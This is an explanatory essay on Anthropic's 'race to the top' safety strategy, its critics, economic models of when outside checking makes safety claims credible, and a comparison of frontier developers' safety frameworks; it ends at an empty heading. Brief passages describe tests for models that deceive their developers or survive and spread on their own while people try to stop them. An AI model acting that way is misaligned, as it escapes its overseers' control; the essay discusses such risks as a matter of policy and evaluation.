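# Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy and its dependence on outside checks

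## What Anthropic means by a race to the top

"Race to the top" is what Anthropic, an American AI company, calls its theory of how one company can make a whole industry safer. The theory is that if a leading developer keeps high safety standards and still succeeds commercially, its competitors will come under pressure to raise theirs. The name plays on "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety work to keep up with one another because a rival can release first while they are still testing.

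Anthropic builds the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his co-founders. They expected AI to grow far more capable as companies spent more on computing power and data. Amodei said in 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that they did not feel OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building it carefully. OpenAI and Google are now Anthropic's main rivals. All three are frontier developers, which means they build the most capable AI models of their time.

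The theory is only interesting for practices that use up a company's money, staff or time, because these are harder for rivals to copy than a statement about caring about safety. Amodei gave two examples at the Council on Foreign Relations. From its early days, Anthropic paid a team to work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and published the results, though the work had no commercial value for about four years. It also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly because its staff were unsure how safe the model was and partly because they did not want to "kick off a race". Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences.

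### The phrase from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Anthropic published an account of its strategy, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The essay gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and said Anthropic would release a steady stream of safety research for the whole field to use. In his notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it never discussed anyone's incentives, such as whether other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. The race to the top is in effect Anthropic's answer to this objection.

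An early version came that September, when Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This was a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, so the quickest way to resume training was to solve the safety problem. If every frontier developer adopted such a rule, competition would push them all to finish their safety work, and the company keenest to win commercially would have the strongest reason to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* expressed the same hope to the British government.

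In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, Amodei extended the race to the top from companies to countries. He wanted them to build on each other's frameworks until governments turned the best parts into compulsory testing and auditing. He called the RSP a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He also said that writing it took 10 to 20% of his time for three months, and half of a co-founder's.

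Later statements are less specific about the mechanism. In TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argued that the way Anthropic competes in the market could spark the race. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". By then he no longer thought setting an example was enough. He called for the industry to slow its progress, pledged that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, and asked governments to make other frontier developers do the same.

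*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives the fullest account. It defines the race to the top as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and "using market-like forces" to bring them about elsewhere. The original 2023 version relied on a rule that a company had to meet before moving on to its next model. (Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause in February 2026.) The later version relies on people who prefer to join, buy from or praise a responsible company.

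Amodei is also firm that he does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe ...". The two ideas are easy to confuse because both give a safety-minded company a reason to be in front. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sets out a plan of the other kind, for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) seriously would build up a lead over those that do not, then stop and use the time for safety research until the others had nearly caught up. In a race to the top, the lead is instead a way to influence rivals, so it would be worthless if they never changed their behaviour.

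Not everyone believes that Anthropic keeps to this distinction. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there to do alignment research, and then finish the job. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of AI developers, says the usual excuse of AI leaders is that they can race more safely than the competition. He allows that such a person might be right to build the technology, but holds that they then owe the world every effort to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei's theory amounts to a claim that Anthropic is making that effort. Whether the effort succeeds depends on how one company's conduct affects the others.

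### How one company's practices reach the others

The simplest route is publication. Amodei expects other companies to adopt technical safety innovations once they can read about them. Candidates include Anthropic's interpretability research and constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. A rival can adopt a published method because it is free and useful, whatever it thinks of Anthropic. Publication is less effective for safety practices that don't benefit the company adopting them, at least in the short run. For example, a paper can explain how to run three more months of tests, but it doesn't give a company a reason to wait that long.

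For practices like that, the theory relies on outsiders to reward the company that takes on the burden. Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because the pressure comes from many uncoordinated choices, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

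The logic is sound. Frontier developers compete hard for a small pool of researchers, and a company that keeps losing them over X can work out how much the lack of X hurts its recruiting. But the story is thin evidence, because Amodei names no practice and no company, and "interested" could cover anything from a new policy to a new line in a recruiter's pitch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but sees how it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite X whether or not it affected their choice, which gives the company that lost the candidate a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei's own wording also suggests that the candidates chose Anthropic for what it was *known* for, before they had worked there.

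Amodei's remaining route is public oversight. He argues that society can oversee the industry better if a company publishes detailed analyses of the risks its models pose. Rivals need not be persuaded, because legislators and regulators who have learned what to ask for can put pressure on them. Of the arguments in the 2023 summit speech, this one has changed least. It also depends most on a company's candour, since regulators would ask for too little if they relied on an analysis that understated the risks.

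### The pull from the front and its price

Amodei holds that this strategy works better for a company in the lead. A laggard that tests its models carefully proves little, because rivals can attribute its caution to its weak position or blame the caution for that position. A leader that does the same shows that a company can be careful and still win. In October 2026 Amodei defended this view in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had published a list of Anthropic's failings. He wrote that the forces behind his strategy are "hugely more effective" when a company at the frontier sets the example (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

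Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this strategy. He writes that the leading company pulls others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". When the leader advances, its rivals learn what is possible and have a reason to spend more on catching up. Everyone, including Anthropic, then has less time to make the next models safe.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there before resigning in 2026, thinks the strategy's downsides have been too great. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a gradual change in Anthropic's position. At first the company was unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. In September 2026, the media scholar Dave Karpf wrote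 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Zarkesh says Anthropic has sped up AI development in three ways. The company itself advanced the frontier. It helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's outputs (a technique called distillation). And it pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He also gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its published research, its work on regulation and some recent sacrifices, but finds its net effect on the world hard to justify.

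His letter also points to a problem with the theory. Anthropic's case for leading rests largely on distrust of whoever would lead in its place, so the company has an ongoing reason to think badly of the competitors it hopes to influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that setting an example influences rivals less when trust is missing.

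Amodei answers that the record as a whole supports the strategy. He concedes "many mistakes" but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for the sake of its mission, and he listed examples in his reply to Calvin. He also argues that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

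This answers only part of the objection. Costly decisions are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they don't show that rivals changed their behavior in response, or that the change was worth the time lost. In 2025 Amodei called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But if the race to the top works, each company has been changing the other, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

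The argument depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by coming second, not on whether it has done good. Amodei has given two different answers. In October he said that leading made the forces "hugely more effective". In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, but "just doesn't work quite as powerfully". If the footnote is nearer the truth, Anthropic could stay slightly behind, keep most of its influence and speed up the field less. Mowshowitz focuses on this admission. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top", and since he considers that top far too low, he doesn't think running both races is worthwhile. Anthropic has publicly taken the opposite position from the footnote, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark was on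 Calvin's list, and Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

The claim that Anthropic has improved its rivals' practices has more support than the claim that it had to lead to do so. Even CA23, who considers the company's strategy deeply flawed, grants that it has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would have been. The support for the second claim is mostly Amodei's own statement that he has learned it repeatedly.

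### The documents and the people who check them

Recruits, customers, reporters and regulators can reward good practice only if they hear about it, and most of what they hear comes from documents the companies write. Safety frameworks such as the RSP describe what a company intends to do. Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a new model to describe the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are recurring assessments of how dangerous its models are, given its safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July covers what the company may redact from these reports and how outsiders review them.

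Some of those outsiders are professional evaluators, who test models or examine a company's claims about them. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, and reviews developers' assessments of risk. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it advised Anthropic on the first RSP. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers, or hides what it is trying to do.

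Other checkers, including Calvin, have no special access. Amodei began his reply to Calvin by thanking him, and added that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise frontier AI companies. He made a stronger claim about evaluators in the September essay, where he called their presence inside a company the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He described their task as verifying that the company sticks to its safety practices and commitments.

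## Why matching depends on what outsiders can check

Amodei's accounts of the race to the top imply an argument with six premises:

1. A leading company adopts a safety practice that costs it something.
2. Recruits, customers, journalists and regulators learn of the practice.
3. They reward the company for it.
4. Rivals notice the reward.
5. Rivals adopt the practice itself, and not only the announcement.
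6. The leading company keeps the practice up.

Outside checking matters most when audiences learn of a practice, when rivals adopt it and when the leader has to keep it up. At each point, a company can save money by skipping the work and still benefit if people believe it is doing it. The leader's reward also depends on checking, though less directly, because recruits who doubt every company's claims have no reason to prefer one over another. Rivals can see the reward without outside checks, since they can count the candidates who turn them down.

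### Objections to the premises

One can doubt that Anthropic made its sacrifices for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's defence of the company's record, which included holding back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A rival that copies a delay still delays its own model whatever Anthropic's reasons were, so those reasons matter less for the race to the top than for predicting what Anthropic will do once the other considerations have gone.

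Some of what a company does needs no inspector because it happens in public. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. Anybody could follow that dispute in the news. But the public can't see how long a company tests a model, whether its staff set aside an awkward result, or how well it guards its models against theft, so people have only the company's word on these things unless someone checks.

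The App Store episode is also some evidence that people reward a company for taking a stand, though a few days of downloads may reflect politics more than safety. The reward for ordinary safety work is probably weaker, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the customer. A business that uses Claude to answer its customers' emails gains almost nothing from tests for bioweapons risk. Safety work appeals more to recruits, since many of them care about such risks.

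Even when rivals follow, they may have had reasons other than the leader's reward. Meta published a safety framework in early 2025, which it describes as in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises it signed in May 2024 around a government summit in Seoul. A critical post about it, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted several more frameworks within the week, as companies tried to appear to meet those commitments before the next summit in Paris. The governments' deadline explains that timing better than competition for staff does. Anthropic may still deserve some credit if its policy shaped what the governments asked for.

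Meta's framework also shows how a rival can match an announcement without adopting the demanding conduct behind it. The framework includes a condition under which Meta would stop developing a model, but according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Meta could easily avoid ever triggering it. The company could describe a narrower use for the model, or point to drastic safeguards that would make the model safe but much less useful. A written promise still gives employees and critics something to quote back at the company later, but this helps only if somebody compares the promise with the company's conduct.

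On whether the leader will keep up its own practices, Max Tegmark told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about unregulated AI. He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety, and it had withdrawn its promise to pause the month before. A company might still keep up a practice because it cares about the result, whether or not anyone is watching. This is a strong reply, but it defends less of the theory than one might expect.

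### What economists found about hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when only sellers know the quality of their goods. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at the same price. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and tends to keep it. The average car on sale then gets worse, the price falls, and owners of mid-quality cars stop selling too.

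In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars of quality 1 or below, which average 0.5. Buyers value that average at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

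A company chooses the quality of its safety practices and can change it next month, which makes the problem worse than it is with cars. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge sellers by an average, most of the return on one seller's good quality goes to the whole group. A developer that tests its models carefully improves the reputation of AI companies in general, so careless rivals benefit too. The remedies he listed included guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets customers retaliate by buying less in future if the quality disappoints. Anthropic's reputation for safety is a brand in this sense, but customers can't retaliate if they don't know that its safety practices have got worse.

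A defender of Anthropic might answer that it does more than talk, since it gives up revenue. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an expensive act is informative. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education, because they keep 1.25 after paying for it, which is more than the lower wage of 1. The others would keep only 0.5, so they take the lower wage. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

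A sacrifice is therefore informative if it would have been greater for an insincere company. A delayed release may not meet this condition, because a rich company that cared only about its image could afford one too. Letting in an outside evaluator who is free to publish is more informative, because it hurts a company with nothing to hide far less than one that has been cutting corners. Outsiders must also be able to observe the practice, as Spence's employers could see how much education a worker had. Otherwise it can't serve as a signal, however much the company gives up.

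### When companies disclose without a law

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers will voluntarily reveal everything if buyers can verify what they reveal. This is the most encouraging result for the race to the top. In Grossman's example, a seller of apples in closed boxes may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller states that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

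Grossman concentrated on a single seller, but his reasoning is easy to follow with three competing companies. Suppose that A tests each model for twelve weeks, B for six weeks and C not at all. Audiences know the industry's average but not how much each company tests, and they reward each company in proportion to the testing they think it does. While all three keep quiet, each gets credit for six weeks. A then publishes its records and gets credit for twelve. B and C now get credit for only three weeks each, the average of the two, so B publishes as well and gets credit for its six. Everyone can then infer from C's silence that it does no testing. C will get credit for any week of testing it adds and can prove, which is the race to the top as Amodei describes it.

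Now suppose nobody can check the records. B and C announce twelve weeks too, and audiences go back to crediting each company with the average of six. If A cuts its testing to six weeks, the average falls only to four, so A saves six weeks of work and loses only two weeks of credit. B has the same incentive to cut. Testing falls towards zero while all three companies keep announcing twelve weeks.

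The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Grossman considers only statements that buyers can check for free, which rules out vague ones, such as a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". An AI company's statement that it takes safety seriously is also too vague, but a statement that it ran certain tests for twelve weeks is specific enough to check. Buyers must also know that the seller knows the quality of its product. A developer that never tested a model for dangerous abilities has no bad result to conceal. If outsiders excuse its silence as ignorance, it has a reason not to run the test.

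Milgrom's buyer can even tell when the seller is withholding something. He can therefore verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which would be hard for someone reading a company's Risk Report. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he heard, but he learns less than he could have. Most readers of a long system card are in a similar position.

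Grossman argues that a seller can use a warranty to show quality that buyers can't verify directly. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see it break down, and promising free repairs costs a maker of bad cars more than a maker of good ones. Warranties work poorly for frontier AI because some of the most important failures are rare and could be catastrophic. Waiting for such a failure would be a dangerous way to learn about a company's safety practices.

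Whether one company's openness leads others to disclose more also depends on whether they are harmed by hiding information or by disclosing it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models several parties who each decide how much to reveal. Under some conditions, one party's candour encourages the others to reveal more if concealing or falsifying information harms them, and less if disclosing it does. The model fits AI companies only loosely, but it is a reason not to assume that a detailed Risk Report from Anthropic will prompt rivals to publish their own. They are more likely to follow if hiding information harms them, and that harm comes largely from scrutiny.

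### How much checking is enough

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the dependence on checking. Let *c* be the cost of a safety practice, *a* the cost of announcing it, and *R* the reward a company earns when audiences believe in it. If a company announces the practice without following it, critics expose it with probability *q*, and it then loses *L*. Much of *L* would be future business. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high for the sake of future profits.

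A company that follows the practice and announces it earns *R* − *a* − *c*. One that only announces it earns *R* − *a* − *qL* on average, and one that does neither earns nothing. A company that has already made the announcement will therefore follow the practice if *c* is no more than *qL*. The size of the reward doesn't affect this choice, because the company collects it either way.

Suppose the practice costs 10, and the leader would lose 40 if exposed for skipping it, since its reputation rests on safety. The leader keeps the practice if the chance of exposure is at least 0.25. A rival with less reputation to lose, which would lose only 15, keeps it if the chance is at least about 0.67. If the reward is 20 and the announcement costs 1, the payoffs are as follows.

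| Chance of exposure | Real practice | Announcement only, leader | Announcement only, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 15.25 |
| 0.70 | 9 | −9 | 8.5 |

A one-in-four chance of exposure is just enough to make the leader keep its word. At that level, the rival makes 15.25 by copying the announcement and 9 by copying the practice, so it copies only the announcement. Critics who concentrate on Anthropic because it promises the most could hold Anthropic to its promises and still have little effect on its competitors.

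Different sources of scrutiny add up. Two critics who work independently, each with a 15% chance of catching a false claim, will together catch it about 28% of the time. That is enough to keep the leader from dropping the practice, but neither critic would be enough alone. If one loses access or funding, the leader gains a reason to drop it, even if the other works as hard as before. How good the checkers are also depends on who pays them, and older industries offer field evidence on this.

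Critics may also wrongly accuse an honest company. Suppose they do so with probability *f*, and that a false accusation does as much damage as a correct one. The leader then keeps the practice only if *c* is no more than (*q* − *f*)*L*. If critics catch 30% of false claims but also discredit 10% of true ones, (*q* − *f*)*L* is 8, and the leader no longer keeps a practice with *c* = 10. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day". But daily criticism gives a company a reason to behave better only if behaving better reduces the criticism.

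All of this assumes that audiences believe what companies announce. If their belief halves, the reward falls from 20 to 10 and the real practice yields minus 1 instead of 9, so a company that wanted only the reward would never start. The rival that bluffs would still gain 7.5 from the announcement alone, given a 10% chance of exposure. General cynicism about AI companies would thus drive out honest practice first, much as lemons drive good cars out of the used-car market. Checking that distinguishes one company from another keeps honest practice profitable.

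The model is crude. Exposure hurts a company less if its customers have nowhere better to go, and a practice is a bigger disadvantage when a competitor is close behind. Nobody has measured these effects for frontier developers. Still, the model shows that the leader and its rivals can need very different amounts of checking, and that a modest loss of scrutiny can matter a lot near the threshold.

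### A company that cares about safety anyway

So far the companies in the model want only rewards, and Anthropic would reject that description of itself. Suppose a company also values the practice for its own sake, by an amount *v*. It keeps the practice if *c* is no more than *qL* + *v*. If *v* is 12, the company will keep a practice that costs 10 even with no critics. Even when audiences halve their belief, its net gain is 11. Its internal governance or the law might also require the practice.

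This is the strongest reply to Tegmark, and it may be true of Anthropic. But outsiders can't see *v*. A company with no interest in safety can make the same announcement, and audiences will give both companies the same credit. The sincere company then keeps up its practice, while its rivals do better by copying only the announcement. Anthropic would still be careful, but its care would no longer put pressure on other companies.

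Reputation solves part of the problem. *The Confidence Game* (2026) credits Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, with the insight that a player may imitate another type when others are unsure which type it is. An indifferent company might behave like a caring one for years to build a reputation. But it would have no reason to imitate conduct that nobody could observe, and it would stop once it could gain more than the reputation was worth by doing so. For a frontier developer, this might happen when its models are most valuable, which is also when they are likely to be most dangerous. A sincere company faces a milder form of the same problem, because its people can come to believe that a practice isn't worthwhile after all.

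### What can spread without critics

Published techniques need the least trust, because a rival can test them on its own models without knowing whether Anthropic uses them as carefully as it says. Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition as a whole, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His argument is more plausible for tools that improve a product than for safeguards that delay it.

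A leader can also show that a safeguard is affordable. Once one company has put a strict filter on its model and kept its customers, rivals can no longer argue that the filter would ruin them, and regulators can ask why they don't have one. Users can test the filter themselves. An internal security measure is harder to use as proof, because outsiders can't learn anything from its cost unless they know it exists.

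Customers who suffer when a model misbehaves also give its provider a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build products on its system. Accidents cost those firms money, so they either train a safer version themselves or pay the provider for more safety training. The paper assumes that the provider faces no legal liability and no direct damage to its reputation, so this incentive doesn't depend on critics exposing anyone. However, it is limited to harms that paying customers feel. A firm will pay to stop a chatbot from misleading its clients, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus.

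### The companies at the back

Even with perfect checking, it would still be difficult to get every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this the adoption problem in "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", an April 2025 post in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Adler accepts that competition can improve safety, since customers get upset when a model is untrustworthy, and once one company finds a fix, others come under pressure to find one quickly. But he distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely.

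How quickly competitors match a safety practice also matters. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as evidence that the race to the top works, yet Meta took 17 months longer to publish one. Adler wants governments to "lift up the floor" by requiring minimum safety practices. He had earlier proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that a company wouldn't fall behind by taking the time to test carefully. He adds that Anthropic, to his knowledge, has never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

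The examples above support his point. When audiences could check every company's records, they learned that C did no testing, but nothing stopped C from releasing its models. If its customers didn't mind, C would have no reason to change. In the numerical model, a developer whose audiences offer a reward of 8 would lose 3 by adopting the practice, even if everyone believed the developer and critics never made a mistake. Such a developer could make no promise, and critics would have no false claim to expose. If its models were dangerous enough, the care other companies took with theirs would offer little protection.

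Amodei has come to a similar view about some of the most serious risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits, but that the intensity of the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes. He believed that "the only solution is legislation" for that danger.

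## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the frameworks that followed it

Anthropic's main evidence for the race to the top is the spread of documents like its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, and within a year and a half most of the large American developers had a safety framework too. The frameworks are public, so anyone can compare rivals' frameworks with Anthropic's, but it is much harder to find out whether the companies follow them.

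### How the 2023 policy worked

If a model turned out to have a certain dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and spread on its own.

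To define the threshold for surviving and spreading, Anthropic drew up a list of tasks, with advice from ARC Evals, that a model would have to manage to gather resources and keep itself running while nobody tried to stop it. A model crossed the threshold if it succeeded at half of the tasks overall, or if it could reach that score after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. The extra training counted because someone who stole the model could easily afford it.

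Models gain abilities during training, so a company that tests too rarely can train one past a dangerous level before noticing. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It also designed the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point were 600 units, for example, a model should trigger the tests at 100. In the worst case, a model is tested at 99 units and doesn't quite trigger them, and its next test comes at 396, about a third below the danger point.

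If the tests triggered a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if it met the ASL-3 security standard. This required protecting the model well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it, and that even states could do so only at significant expense. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause training until it had built that protection and defined the next safety level. If the model already had the dangerous capabilities, the company had to secure it immediately and consider deleting it. Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts had also spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get its help with causing a catastrophe, and failed. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

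The policy allowed Anthropic to end a pause by concluding that its tests had been too cautious and writing new ones. This was scientifically reasonable, since early tests were bound to be crude, but it left the company to decide for itself whether a pause was justified. The employee in charge of the policy reported each quarter to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing directors. Anthropic would publish test results "where possible" after a model's release. Critics could therefore read the rules in full but saw little of how Anthropic applied them.

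### Who followed, and when

OpenAI was the first large rival to follow, three months after Anthropic's policy came out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

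At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft that month and a fuller version in August.

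The French company Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, but it still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had none either. Five of the nine companies in the Index had published one.

### What the rivals copied

The leading frameworks share a basic design. Each company names some dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards it will use for models that cross it. Copying this design takes a few months of staff time. The more demanding parts are a duty to stop, rules for models that only the company's own staff use, outside audits and strong security.

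The table below compares the texts in force at the start of June 2026 on three of these points, using the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for its reviewers. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

| Company and date of text | Duty to stop | Use inside the company | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No unconditional duty since February 2026 | Risk Reports cover decisions to use models internally | Roughly yearly, on whether it followed its procedures |
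| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at the "High" level, and no further development at "Critical", without sufficient safeguards | Safeguards required at "Critical" | Security controls only |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | High-risk uses, for some risks only | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | No release without an executive's approval | Internal-use reports | None |
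| xAI, August 2025 | None, though it may shut systems down temporarily | Intends to publish information | None |

The strength of a duty to stop depends on who can enforce it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee can then reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind's framework lists several councils that might review a decision but doesn't make any one of them responsible. xAI's framework doesn't name anyone to decide on releases, and it allows that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a test has found.

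Internal use matters because a company's staff use its most capable models for weeks or months before the public does. Of the companies in the Index, only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to this period. It said outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Its rivals may do no better, but they avoided the same criticism by not disclosing their timing.

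Google DeepMind's framework is the most systematic on security. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a scale of security levels up to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind recommends a little more than SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. However, it adopts the goals of RAND's levels without the concrete measures attached to them, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had fallen short.

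xAI shows most clearly how a company can match the words alone. It is one of the few developers to set numerical thresholds, including one for questions about biology and chemistry that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But it ties no particular safeguard to them, so nothing definite follows when a model crosses one.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

The Index gives the most recent grades. Seven researchers and governance experts read evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded each company from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give a framework's account of risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. A "C" means a basic framework without clear thresholds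 or details of governance. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December.

| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D+ | D |

If Anthropic were raising its rivals' standards, their grades should rise towards its own. Meta's did, after it published a more detailed framework in April. But the four rivals' average fell from 1.8 in December to 1.75 in July on the Index's numerical scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0, while Anthropic's score rose from 2.3 to 2.7. Half a year is a short time, and a few reviewers can easily shift an average by a third of a grade, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

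Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it withdrew its promise to pause. The reviewers liked the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review, though one thought the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A single grade may not show that a company has given up a demanding promise while gaining marks for better procedures.

A larger problem is that the grades are mostly based on documents. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it could therefore get good grades until someone found out.

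### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

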